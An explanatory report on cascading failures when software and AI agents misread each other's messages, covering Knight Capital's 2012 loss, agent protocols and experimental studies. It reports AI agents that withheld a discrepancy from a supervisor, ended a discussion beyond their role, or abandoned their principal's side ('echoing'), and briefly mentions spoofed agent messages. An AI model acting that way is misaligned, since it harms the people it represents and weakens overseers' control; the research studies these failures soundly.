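# Cascading failures when automated agents misread each other in business systems

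## What is a cascade of misread messages between automated agents?

Companies have sent each other orders, invoices and prices by computer for decades. Increasingly, the receiving software also decides how to respond, and acts without anyone reading the message first. In a cascade of misread messages, one program acts on a meaning the sender did not intend, and its action prompts further wrong actions by other programs, inside or outside the same company. The first mistake may be trivial, and most of the damage can come from the actions that follow.

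Interest in the problem has grown with the arrival of agents that run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations already use these agents to process documents and answer customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are beginning to deal with each other across business units and company boundaries. The best-documented failures, however, are older and involve conventional trading and cloud software.

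### An order for twelve

In an invented example, a café chain's buying agent sends a wholesaler the line "oat milk, 12", meaning twelve cartons. The wholesaler's order agent handles oat milk in cases of 24, so it reads this as twelve cases and books 288 cartons. It returns a confirmation that also lists the number 12. The buying agent sees that the numbers match and closes the order.

The error then spreads to other agents, even though every message has the correct format. The wholesaler's stock agent logs that 288 cartons have left the shelf and that the remaining stock is below the minimum, so it orders another pallet from the manufacturer. A forecasting program records a twenty-four-fold jump in this customer's demand and raises next month's estimate. A transport agent books a larger van. The café chain's payment agent checks the invoice against the order. If it compares only quantities,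 it matches 12 with 12 and pays.

An *agent* is software that receives messages, decides, and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. It does not need artificial intelligence, so a stock-control program with a fixed reorder rule qualifies. An *AI agent* is an agent that runs on a language model. Reid and colleagues use the term more broadly. They study only language-model agents, which repeatedly plan a step, act, and observe the result, but they note that rule-based automation also follows such a loop and count it as another form of AI agent. This report uses the narrower sense because fixed rules and language models fail in different ways.

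A *signal* is anything that an agent treats as information about another agent. It can be a message or behaviour, such as a price, an order, a trading volume, or 288 cartons leaving a shelf. The forecasting program in the example worked from the café chain's apparent purchases and never received a message from the chain.

A *misreading* happens when the receiver acts on a meaning that the sender did not intend or that the facts do not support. Both halves of the definition are needed. The wholesaler's order agent gave "12" a meaning that the café chain never intended. The manufacturer's agent, by contrast, took the request for a pallet exactly as the stock agent meant it, and still acted on something false, since no customer wanted that much oat milk. (Software "reads" only in a thin sense. A program gives a signal its meaning by what it does next.)

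A *cascade* is a failure in which one wrong action causes further wrong actions in other agents or systems. If everything had stopped after the wholesaler booked 288 cartons, the misreading would have caused an inconvenient delivery but no cascade. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish the isolated error that a faulty output causes in a single-agent system from the chain of errors it can start in a system with several agents.

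Finally, *machine speed* means acting faster than the people responsible can notice, understand and respond. It depends on the people as well as the software, so no fixed number of seconds defines it. In the oat milk example, the cascade could take four seconds or forty minutes to pass through the two companies, and either would be machine speed if the purchasing manager checks orders at nine each morning.

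### The fault and its spread

The wholesaler's agent took "12" to mean cases, and nothing stopped the error from spreading. These are separate problems with separate remedies. A field for the unit of measure would have prevented the misreading, while a limit on unusual reorders would have contained the damage even if no one knew what "12" meant.

A prominent list of risks for AI agents uses the same distinction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed over more than a year. The eighth entry is "Cascading Failures" (ASI08). In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), defines it as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and amplifies harm through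 chains of autonomous actions. Adversa AI, a security company, quotes OWASP as saying that the entry concerns how faults spread and grow, whatever their origin. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists symptoms including rapid propagation, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

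No entry on the list clearly covers the misreading itself. The seventh, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", has the closest name, but Sotiropoulos describes it in terms of messages that someone can spoof, alter or replay, and his example is an attacker who registers a fake agent. He mentions missing checks on what messages mean, but as a way for someone to tamper with them. The café chain's "12" came from a genuine sender and arrived intact.

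Faults in automated agents can do harm without an attacker, although security lists naturally focus on attackers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. In 92 of them, a safety failure occurred with no adversary involved, and 87 of those 92 had real consequences for someone. Kumar, HN and colleagues stress that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, because it is a selection of public disclosures. It also covers much besides misread messages. Still, it shows a gap in testing, because all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, start with an attacker.

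Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a constructed scenario that involves a misreading but no attacker. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Defence agents downstream accept the alert as authoritative and run their automated playbooks, which shut down services and cut off parts of the network, so the company causes its own outage. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries and lists a named incident for six of them, but not for cascading failures.

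The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, split the problem in a similar way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways a group of AI agents can fail inside a single organisation. "Cascading reliability failures" and "inter-agent communication failures" are separate items on the list, each with its own invented example.

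A cascading reliability failure can occur in a manufacturer's supply chain when a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes 10.5K units of a product for 105K. The procurement agent then places rush orders for materials at premium prices. A planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. Only the forecasting agent misread its source. The other three did their own tasks competently but accepted a forecast that was ten times too large.

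The institute illustrates communication failures with a power cut. An agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation "is now stable", which to an engineer means that it is no longer about to fail but is still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use. Thousands of appliances come on at once, the substation overloads, and a worse blackout follows. Neither agent made an error by its own standards, and the failure arose because they understood one word differently, as with cartons and cases.

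The substation story also shows how easily the two categories overlap, since the communication failure in it leads to a second blackout. The same 2025 report acknowledges that small misunderstandings can accumulate as messages pass along a chain of agents. The institute still kept the categories separate in its 2026 follow-up, where a cascading reliability failure starts with an error by a single agent. A cascade of misread messages belongs to both categories because it begins as a communication failure and then spreads from agent to agent. A company that assesses the two risks separately could pass both assessments and still be exposed to the combination.

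### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

These examples are hypothetical, but a real event involving older software has a thorough official record. Knight Capital Americas, a stockbroker based in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its systems spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These facts come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

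The central system was an order router called SMARS. It received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from other parts of Knight's systems, split them as needed into smaller "child" orders, and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS was an agent, even though it contained no language model, because it received messages, decided how to divide and direct them, and acted without a person approving each step.

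The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. To activate that code, the programmers reused an existing flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. Years earlier, "yes" had switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. Knight planned to replace Power Peg with the new code, so that "yes" would have only its new meaning.

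Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. "Yes" now meant one thing if an order went to one of the seven updated servers and another if it went to the eighth.

An older change made this far more dangerous. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped the code when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. For a customer's order of 1,000 shares, code with a working counter might send ten child orders of 100 shares each and then stop, but without one it would keep sending them. Another part of Knight's order system did register that the customers' orders were complete, but that information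 never reached SMARS.

The misread flag was the initial fault, and the displaced counter made it much larger. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would presumably have filled each order by the obsolete Power Peg method and then stopped, and the fault would have drawn little attention outside Knight.

From about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began generating e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and the staff did not generally look at them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the cause.

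When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth applied the flag's old meaning and kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders it produced millions of child orders and 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Executions averaged nearly 19,000 per customer order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

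Knight's trades affected other investors by moving prices. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some investors paid more than they otherwise would have, and some did better. Unusually heavy buying is a sign of demand to the rest of the market, but here the demand did not exist. The SEC's findings cover the price effects but not how other firms' trading programs responded, so the case provides little evidence of a cascade beyond Knight itself. Even inside the firm, most of the growth came from one server repeating itself, whereas in the oat milk example the error passed from one agent to the next.

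Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order went into a holding account, the "33 Account", and senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up there. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions after the trades had taken place and relied entirely on people to watch it. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. Under heavy volume like that morning's, it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

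Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left it largely to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The regulator's account does not give their reasoning, but newly installed code is an obvious thing to suspect when a system misbehaves on the code's first day. This rollback, or return to an earlier recorded state, made things worse. Customer orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes" in the new sense, but the seven servers now read it in the old sense, as the eighth had all morning. Knight had rolled back the receivers of the message but not the senders, which spread the misreading to all eight servers.

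The SEC judged that simple measures could have prevented the failure. A second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter. If staff had treated the 97 e-mails as system alerts, someone could have found the fault before 9:30. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have revealed a problem without any knowledge of flags or Power Peg, because a few hundred orders went in and millions came out.

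Knight had already had a somewhat similar failure in October 2011. It ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using that data to generate live price quotes. The data was in the proper format but described no real market, and misreading it cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

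### From Knight's router to AI agents

Knight's router was conventional software, and the misreading took place within one company, so the case is not a reliable forecast of what AI agents will do. Much of it still applies to them.

Two versions of the same receiver can interpret the same signal differently, and companies update AI agents often. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues write that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and they advise retesting any agent after an update. Correct formatting offers little protection, because an agreed format defines a message's structure but can leave its meaning open. The flag was a valid "yes", just as "12" was a valid quantity. At Knight, warnings also went to people who were not reading them, a monitor needed a knowledgeable person to watch it, and a repair began before anyone had diagnosed the problem.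 These troubles had little to do with the type of software, so they can occur with AI agents too.

Knight's case is less useful for explaining why AI agents misread messages. Each meaning of Knight's flag was written down in code, and an engineer who looked at the eighth server could have found the old one. The server would also have made the same mistake every time, so a single check could have caught it. An AI agent may respond differently to the same input, and Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter its behaviour sharply. It may also make up details missing from an ambiguous message. A buying agent's "12" could be read as cartons in a hundred tests and then as cases in a live order.

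Language models may have one advantage over software like Power Peg, which had no way to detect that an order for a few hundred shares had turned into thousands of trades. An AI agent can at least process a sentence such as "this café has never bought more than a dozen cartons", though it may not act on it. Reid and colleagues expect AI agents typically to accept another agent's flawed output where a person might question it.

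Ownership is the other large difference. Knight owned all eight servers, the systems that fed them and the e-mail accounts that received the warnings. It had the authority to disconnect the router at any moment, but no clear rule about when to do so. When a café chain's agent deals with a wholesaler's, nobody has that authority over both. Each company can switch off its own agent but cannot inspect the other's. Reid and colleagues observe that once an action by an AI agent has crossed into another organisation, the company that started it cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy must wait for people or the law to act. Knight met the same limit once its orders had left the router. Stopping SMARS ended the flow of orders, but the firm still held the unwanted positions and lost the $460 million on them.

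## Why do agents that use the same protocol still misread each other?

A *protocol* is the agreed format and sequence of messages between agents. It usually relies on a *schema*, a machine-readable definition of the fields a message must contain and the values they may take. Software can use the schema to reject, almost instantly, a message that lacks a field or has a word where a number belongs. The café chain's "12" and Knight's reused flag would both have passed this check. The receiver still has to work out what a valid value means, and today's protocols help much less with that.

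### Four kinds of misreading

Agents can misread each other when a term has two meanings. Vijoy Pandey, who heads Cisco's Outshift unit, gives an example in VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article that Outshift sponsored. A sales agent tells the engineering agents that a deal depends on a feature that can support 100,000 users. They build it for 100,000 users in total, but the customer meant 100,000 at the same time. The word "users" seems clear to both sides, so neither has a reason to ask about it.

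A message can also leave out a detail, which the receiver then fills in with a guess. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "book a ticket to New York", which doesn't specify an airport, date or class of travel. Suppose the booking agent picks Kennedy airport and next Tuesday. Its confirmation looks the same as it would if the request had specified both, so the guess is hard to spot afterwards.

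An agent can mistake an outdated status for a current one. For example, a warehouse agent might report at 9:00 that it has 40 pumps in stock. At 9:10 another customer buys 35. At 9:15 a sales agent, relying on the 9:00 report, promises 30 pumps for the next day. The report was true when the warehouse agent sent it, and both agents mean the same thing by "in stock". A timestamp would help only if the sales agent had a rule about how old a stock count may be.

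Finally, a receiver can get every fact right and still mistake a suggestion for an instruction or an approval. Suppose a sales agent writes to a billing agent, "A 15 per cent discount would probably keep this customer." The sales agent meant this as an idea for a manager to consider, but the billing agent issues a discounted invoice. A receiver can also read an approval too broadly. For example, a legal agent that has reviewed one clause replies "no objections", and a purchasing agent signs the whole contract.

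These failures need different checks. A shared dictionary would settle what "users" means, a required field for the airport would prevent the guess, an expiry time would expose the fifteen-minute-old stock count, and labeling each message as a proposal, an order or an approval would help the billing agent. One message can also go wrong in two ways, as when the café chain left out the unit and the wholesaler's agent already had its own meaning for a number without a unit.

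### Agreeing on format and agreeing on meaning

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 agent protocols and examined whether each one helps messages arrive, gives them a common structure, and helps both sides understand them the same way. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A protocol can deliver this with every word in the correct field and still leave it unclear whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois or Springfield, Massachusetts. A human travel agent would ask the customer which one they meant.

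Format is also far easier to check than meaning. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small team of agents that turns a plain-language description of a business into a formal model, which other tools can use to generate code. One agent writes the formal model, and another runs it through a parser, a conventional program that reports syntax errors. A further agent, which runs on a language model, judges whether the formal model matches the user's description. The parser always gives the same result for the same formal model, but the judging agent has to interpret the description itself, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the agent it is checking.

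Designers can build some of the meaning into the format, for example by adding a required unit field to the café chain's order. Yuan and colleagues recommend this precision for units, identifiers and times, including time zones. Such fields help with confusions that somebody has foreseen, provided both companies adopt them. A schema for flight bookings can require an airport code and a date but still leave open whether "book" means to hold a seat for a day or to pay for it now.

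### From FIPA-ACL to MCP and A2A

Researchers were working on this problem in the 1990s, when they developed KQML, a message language for software agents. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed with FIPA-ACL. Each message in these languages includes a verb for what the sender is doing, such as "inform", "request" or "propose". This addresses the billing agent's mistake by marking the discount as a proposal rather than an order.

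FIPA-ACL messages also had an "ontology" field, in which the sender named the vocabulary it was using. (In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate.) Fleming and colleagues point out that the field was only a label. If two agents did not already share a vocabulary, the standard gave them no way to reconcile their versions. A sales agent and an engineering agent could both name "software-contracts" as their vocabulary and still disagree about what "users" meant. These vocabularies were also laborious to build, and Yuan and colleagues describe systems that depended on them as often too rigid for open-ended settings.

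A more fundamental objection was that KQML and FIPA-ACL defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For instance, "telling" another agent something meant trying to make that agent believe it. As Predoaia and colleagues explain, critics replied that agents built by different organisations hide their internal states from each other. If a supplier's agent announces that an order has shipped, neither the customer nor an auditor can check whether the agent "believes" it. Nobody can therefore show that an agent has broken a standard that depends on such states. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this case in 1998 in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*.

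The alternative was to define messages by the commitments they create. If the supplier's agent accepts an order for 500 parts by Friday, it creates a public commitment to deliver them. Later events fulfil, cancel or transfer the commitment, and anyone with the record can check which happened. The approach suits language-model agents because nobody has to establish what a model believes. It would also help with false approvals, since a purchasing agent could look for a recorded commitment before it signed. It does less for unclear terms, since the café chain and the wholesaler could both record a commitment to supply "12" and still disagree about how much oat milk that was.

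The current protocols don't require the heavy ontologies of the earlier languages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. A tool's server lists its functions, with a schema for each, and the agent calls the ones it needs. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) for agents that deal directly with each other. An A2A agent publishes a "card" that describes its abilities and how to reach it. Two agents can then exchange messages and follow a long task through states such as "completed" or "failed". In both protocols, much of the content can be ordinary language, which the receiving model interprets. This makes the protocols easy to adopt, but it also reintroduces ambiguous wording.

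Researchers disagree about how far A2A helps with meaning. Fleming and colleagues argue that A2A and MCP both standardise the envelope of a message but do not manage the meaning of its content. Yuan and colleagues find that A2A explicitly supports clarifying a request and keeping a shared context, and partly supports verifying an interpretation, while MCP has little or no explicit support for any of the three. These ratings come mainly from official specifications and stated design goals, so they do not measure what working systems do.

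The two accounts are compatible, because A2A gives agents a standard way to ask for missing information but leaves each agent to recognise when it should ask. As Predoaia and colleagues describe, an A2A task can pause in a state called "input-required" until the other side supplies more information. An agent that receives the Springfield request can therefore ask which city is meant, but it first has to notice that there are two. In Pandey's example, the engineering agents could have had "input-required" available throughout and never used it, because "100,000 users" looked complete to them.

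With MCP, developers have to build more of this themselves. When Predoaia and colleagues used MCP and A2A for the same modelling task, the MCP version was simpler, but they had to write their own code to track conversations and task progress. A2A had more of this built in but was more complex. They tested one narrow pattern of cooperation and present the results as design observations. Yuan and colleagues write more broadly that when a protocol has no mechanism for settling meaning, developers put one into prompts, adapters and other private code. Two companies can then both use MCP but follow different rules for handling an unclear order, and neither can see the other's rules.

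### What records of AI agents show

These design weaknesses do not show how often agents actually misread each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents a taxonomy of failures that several later studies build on. The researchers ran seven frameworks, software kits for building teams of AI agents, on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators helped examine the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. The team identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The collection has since grown to 1,642 annotated traces.

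Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32 per cent of the failures. In one trace, a supervisor agent told a second agent to log in to a phone service with an e-mail address as the username. The second agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but did not tell the supervisor. The login failed even though every message arrived and was readable.

The 32 per cent is a share of failures, not of messages. The group also covers more than misreading. It includes agents that fail to ask for clarification or ignore another agent's input, and agents whose actions do not match their own reasoning, which can happen without any misunderstanding between agents. Some misreadings may also be counted in other groups. In one case, an agent in a junior role ended a discussion without its superior's consent. Cemri and colleagues treat that as a breach of the agent's role,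 though it also resembles a false approval. Later researchers have questioned assigning each failure a single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists work on the limits of such diagnoses in its comparison of earlier datasets.

The Berkeley traces are also limited by their age and setting. They come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. The agents in each trace also belonged to one team with one goal, unlike a café chain's agent and a wholesaler's. A later project, described in Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the taxonomy to 310 traces of IT operations work with newer models. According to Cemri, Pan and Stoica, Gemini-3-Flash showed an average of 2.6 types of failure per trace, against 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model.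 These results suggest that stronger models fail in fewer ways at once, but the traces record an agent working with its tools, so they provide no updated figure for agents that misread each other. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test based on the Berkeley failures, still describes misalignment as a problem, noting that agents often exchange messages successfully and then fail to combine what each of them knows.

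A study by Salesforce, a business software company, comes closer to trade between firms. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of AI agents opposing roles, such as a hotel guest's agent and the hotel's own. Each agent had private instructions and goals, and the two shared only their messages. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and medical advice to look for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and begins to talk or decide like the other party. In one hotel conversation, the customer's agent started to speak as though it worked for the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted without question.

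Echoing can readily cause a misreading, though it begins when an agent loses its own role rather than when it misreads another agent. The hotel's agent received a proposal from a genuine customer agent, in the customer's place in the conversation, so it had every formal reason to treat the proposal as what the customer wanted. A protocol that verifies the sender's identity would have accepted the proposal.

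Echoing rates in the three commercial settings ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations across the three settings, while GPT-5 did so in 2 to 10 per cent. Most models did best in supply-chain purchasing, where GPT-4o's rate was 17 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in car sales. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 32.8 per cent, only slightly better than the 37.7 per cent for those that do not, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent explicitly that it represented only the customer reduced echoing somewhat but did not eliminate it.

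Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in conversations that ended in a completed transaction or consultation, which were about 93 per cent of the total. A company using the usual measure of success, completed deals, would therefore have counted every echoing conversation they found as a success. The researchers used GPT-4o to detect echoing, and its judgements agreed with those of human reviewers in 91.1 per cent of a sample of 150 conversations. That agreement is good, but it leaves some uncertainty about the lowest echoing rates.

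Echoing fell substantially, to about 9 per cent, when researchers required each reply to have two fields, one stating the agent's role and one containing the message. Only the message text went to the other agent, so the benefit must have come from making the sender restate its role. The researchers tested this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so the overall averages, which include the Gemini models' high rates, are not a fair baseline. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already echoed much less than the rest.

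### Agreeing on meaning before acting

Fleming and colleagues propose that agents agree on the meaning of their terms before they start work. Each agent holds one or more shared contexts, which are published schemas that define the concepts, tasks and required details in a field such as travel. In an opening handshake, one agent lists the contexts and versions it supports, and the other selects one that it also supports. The first agent then locks the choice, and both must check all further content against that context.

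Suppose two agents have locked a travel context that requires an origin, a destination and a date for every flight. One agent asks for a flight from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday. The software matches "Los Angeles" to an airport code and "next Tuesday" to a calendar date, but it can't match "New York" to a single code because the city has more than one airport. It sends back a formal query that names the destination field and the ambiguous value, and holds the booking until it gets an answer. The locked context also has a version number. Comparing such numbers might have revealed that Knight's servers followed different versions of the same flag, provided that each server reported its version correctly.

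The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. In the first, the agent guessed. In the second, it could ask a question in its own words if it chose to. They used two existing collections of requests. One contains general-knowledge questions, 1,172 of which are ambiguous and 830 are not. The other contains flight bookings, 57 of them ambiguous and 273 not, where an ambiguous booking leaves the choice of airline open. They ran every method on Claude Sonnet and on Gemma, a weaker model. These were the scores on the ambiguous requests:

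| Requests and model | Guess | Ask freely | Shared schema and query |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The shared schema beat guessing by 13 to 17 percentage points on the general questions and by 72 points on the flight bookings. Its lead over an agent that could ask questions freely was only 5 to 13 points, so most of the improvement on the flight bookings came from asking questions rather than from the schema. The schema's clearer advantage there was that it needed one call to the language model for each ambiguous booking, while the free-form method needed about three. Even the best method got nearly half of the ambiguous general questions wrong.

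The schema method also raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy on unambiguous flight bookings, from 23 per cent with guessing to 66 per cent. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than resolving ambiguity, perhaps from making the model deal with each field separately. The method brought no gain on unambiguous general questions, where both methods scored 69 per cent.

Fleming and colleagues also tested whether the schema itself made the difference. They kept the same procedure but withheld the list of possible values, so the model had to judge from the request alone whether it was unclear. They ran this version only on Claude Sonnet, with a sample of 300 general questions and the full set of bookings. Accuracy on the ambiguous general questions fell from 51 to 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, but stayed at 72 per cent on the ambiguous bookings.

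They explain that the two tasks call for noticing different kinds of things. Anyone can see that a booking doesn't mention an airline, even without a list of airlines, but a general question can have several readings that people won't notice unless they already know about them. Two of the misreadings described earlier differ in the same way. An agent could catch the missing airport in "book a ticket to New York" with a simple rule that every required detail must be present. To catch the ambiguity in "100,000 users", it would probably need a schema that distinguishes total users from simultaneous ones, which someone would have to write in advance.

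Agora, another protocol that Yuan and colleagues survey, tries to reduce this work. Its agents first negotiate in ordinary language what the fields, units and expected results mean. They record the agreement in a document and refer to the document in later messages by a code computed from its exact text. Any change to the text produces a different code, so neither side can alter it unnoticed. If an exchange fails, the agents can negotiate again, so nobody has to foresee every confusion. But language models conduct the negotiation, and they can miss the same double meaning that an engineer would have missed.

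The tests by Fleming and colleagues left out much of what makes business messages difficult. When an agent asked for clarification, a program always gave it the correct answer. A real sender might answer late, answer wrongly, or guess. If the café chain's buying agent were asked "cartons or cases?" and picked one at random, the two agents would agree on an order that nobody at the chain had chosen. The tests also did not cover outdated information or suggestions taken as orders. The researchers proposed a way for large groups of agents to agree on changes, partly to keep them from acting on outdated beliefs, but did not test it.

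The figures are preliminary. The researchers ran each test once and did not calculate whether the differences could be due to chance. There were only 57 ambiguous flight bookings, all from one service, so Claude Sonnet's score of 72 per cent, against 67 per cent for free-form questions, is a difference of about three bookings. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text or was part of it, and nobody compared this scoring with human judgement.

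All four researchers work for Cisco, which has an interest in the outcome. One of them is Pandey, whose unit now promotes Accord, a protocol for getting agents to agree on a task's intent before they begin. VentureBeat describes Accord as working on top of A2A and MCP, so a company would add it to the protocols it already uses.

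## How does one misreading spread through a network of agents?

The damage from a misreading depends on which other agents read the mistaken agent's output, and on whether they repeat the error or correct it. Researchers have measured both in laboratory experiments with small teams of AI agents. These experiments show how an error can spread, but not how often it does in a working business.

### A model of spread

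Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model an error as an infection that spreads between agents. They draw a team of agents as a network, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output before writing its own. They then follow a single false claim through the network, and say an agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. For instance, when the wholesaler's stock agent ordered another pallet because of the claim that the café chain wanted 288 cartons, it adopted that claim, even if its order never mentioned the café.

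The spread depends on two numbers. β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one neighbour that already holds it, in one round of messages. δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in that round, because it notices the mistake, checks the facts or simply forgets. Suppose s is the probability that an agent holds the claim now, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the same probabilities for the agents it reads. Its probability in the next round is:

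(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

The first part covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet and picks it up from at least one neighbour. Each term such as (1 − βs₁) is the chance that one neighbour doesn't pass the claim on. The product of these terms is the chance that no neighbour passes it on, so 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

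At the start, when hardly any agents hold the claim, their number is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ (rho) is the network's *spectral radius*. Engineers call such a factor a *gain*. The claim spreads if the gain is above 1, which happens when β times ρ is greater than δ, and dies out if the gain is below 1.

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network feeds messages back into itself. It is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. If every agent starts with one copy of a note and, in each round, forwards all its copies to each of its readers, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies eventually grows per round. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, each copy becomes four, so the radius is 4. In a team with four workers and a *hub*, an agent through which most messages pass, a copy becomes four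 when the hub forwards it but stays one when a worker does. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, no copies return to earlier agents and the last agent has no readers, so the copies eventually disappear and the radius is 0.

### A worked example

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues arranged five agents in several ways and ran each arrangement 20 times, for five rounds each time. For the mesh, in which every agent reads every other agent, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The early growth factor is therefore 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.5 per round.

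Suppose one of the five agents starts with the claim. After one round, an average of 2.5 agents hold it. Growth then slows because many of the agents that receive the claim already hold it. At the first round's rate, a second round would give six, more than the whole team. The (1 − s) in the full equation accounts for this slowing, and the equation gives an average of 3.9 agents after two rounds and 4.6 after three. In the actual runs, the claim had reached 98 per cent of the agents by the fifth round.

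The table compares the mesh with two other arrangements. The radius and growth factor follow from the layout and the fitted values.

| Arrangement of five agents | Spectral radius | β | δ | Early growth per round | Agents reached by round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |

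The chain fails the growth condition, since β times zero can never exceed δ, yet the claim reached 92 per cent of the chain's agents. The condition tests whether an error can return to agents that will help spread it again, as it can in the loops that form when agents react to each other's prices or orders. In a chain, the error never returns, but it can reach every agent by passing each step once. The oat milk error travelled this way from the order agent to the stock agent and on to the manufacturer. A company that screened its systems with the growth condition alone would approve a straight sequence of agents in which nearly every one could end up with the error.

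The equation also measures the number of agents involved, not the damage. When the manufacturer's forecasting agent read 10.5K as 105K, the error involved only four agents, and the cost came from what three of them were authorized to buy and book.

The fitted values need caution because the claim in these runs was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if the codeword appeared in its output. The β of 0.37 is therefore the chance of repeating a label, which may differ from the chance of accepting that a café wants 288 cartons. A δ close to zero is also unsurprising, because a random codeword contains nothing an agent could recognize as wrong.

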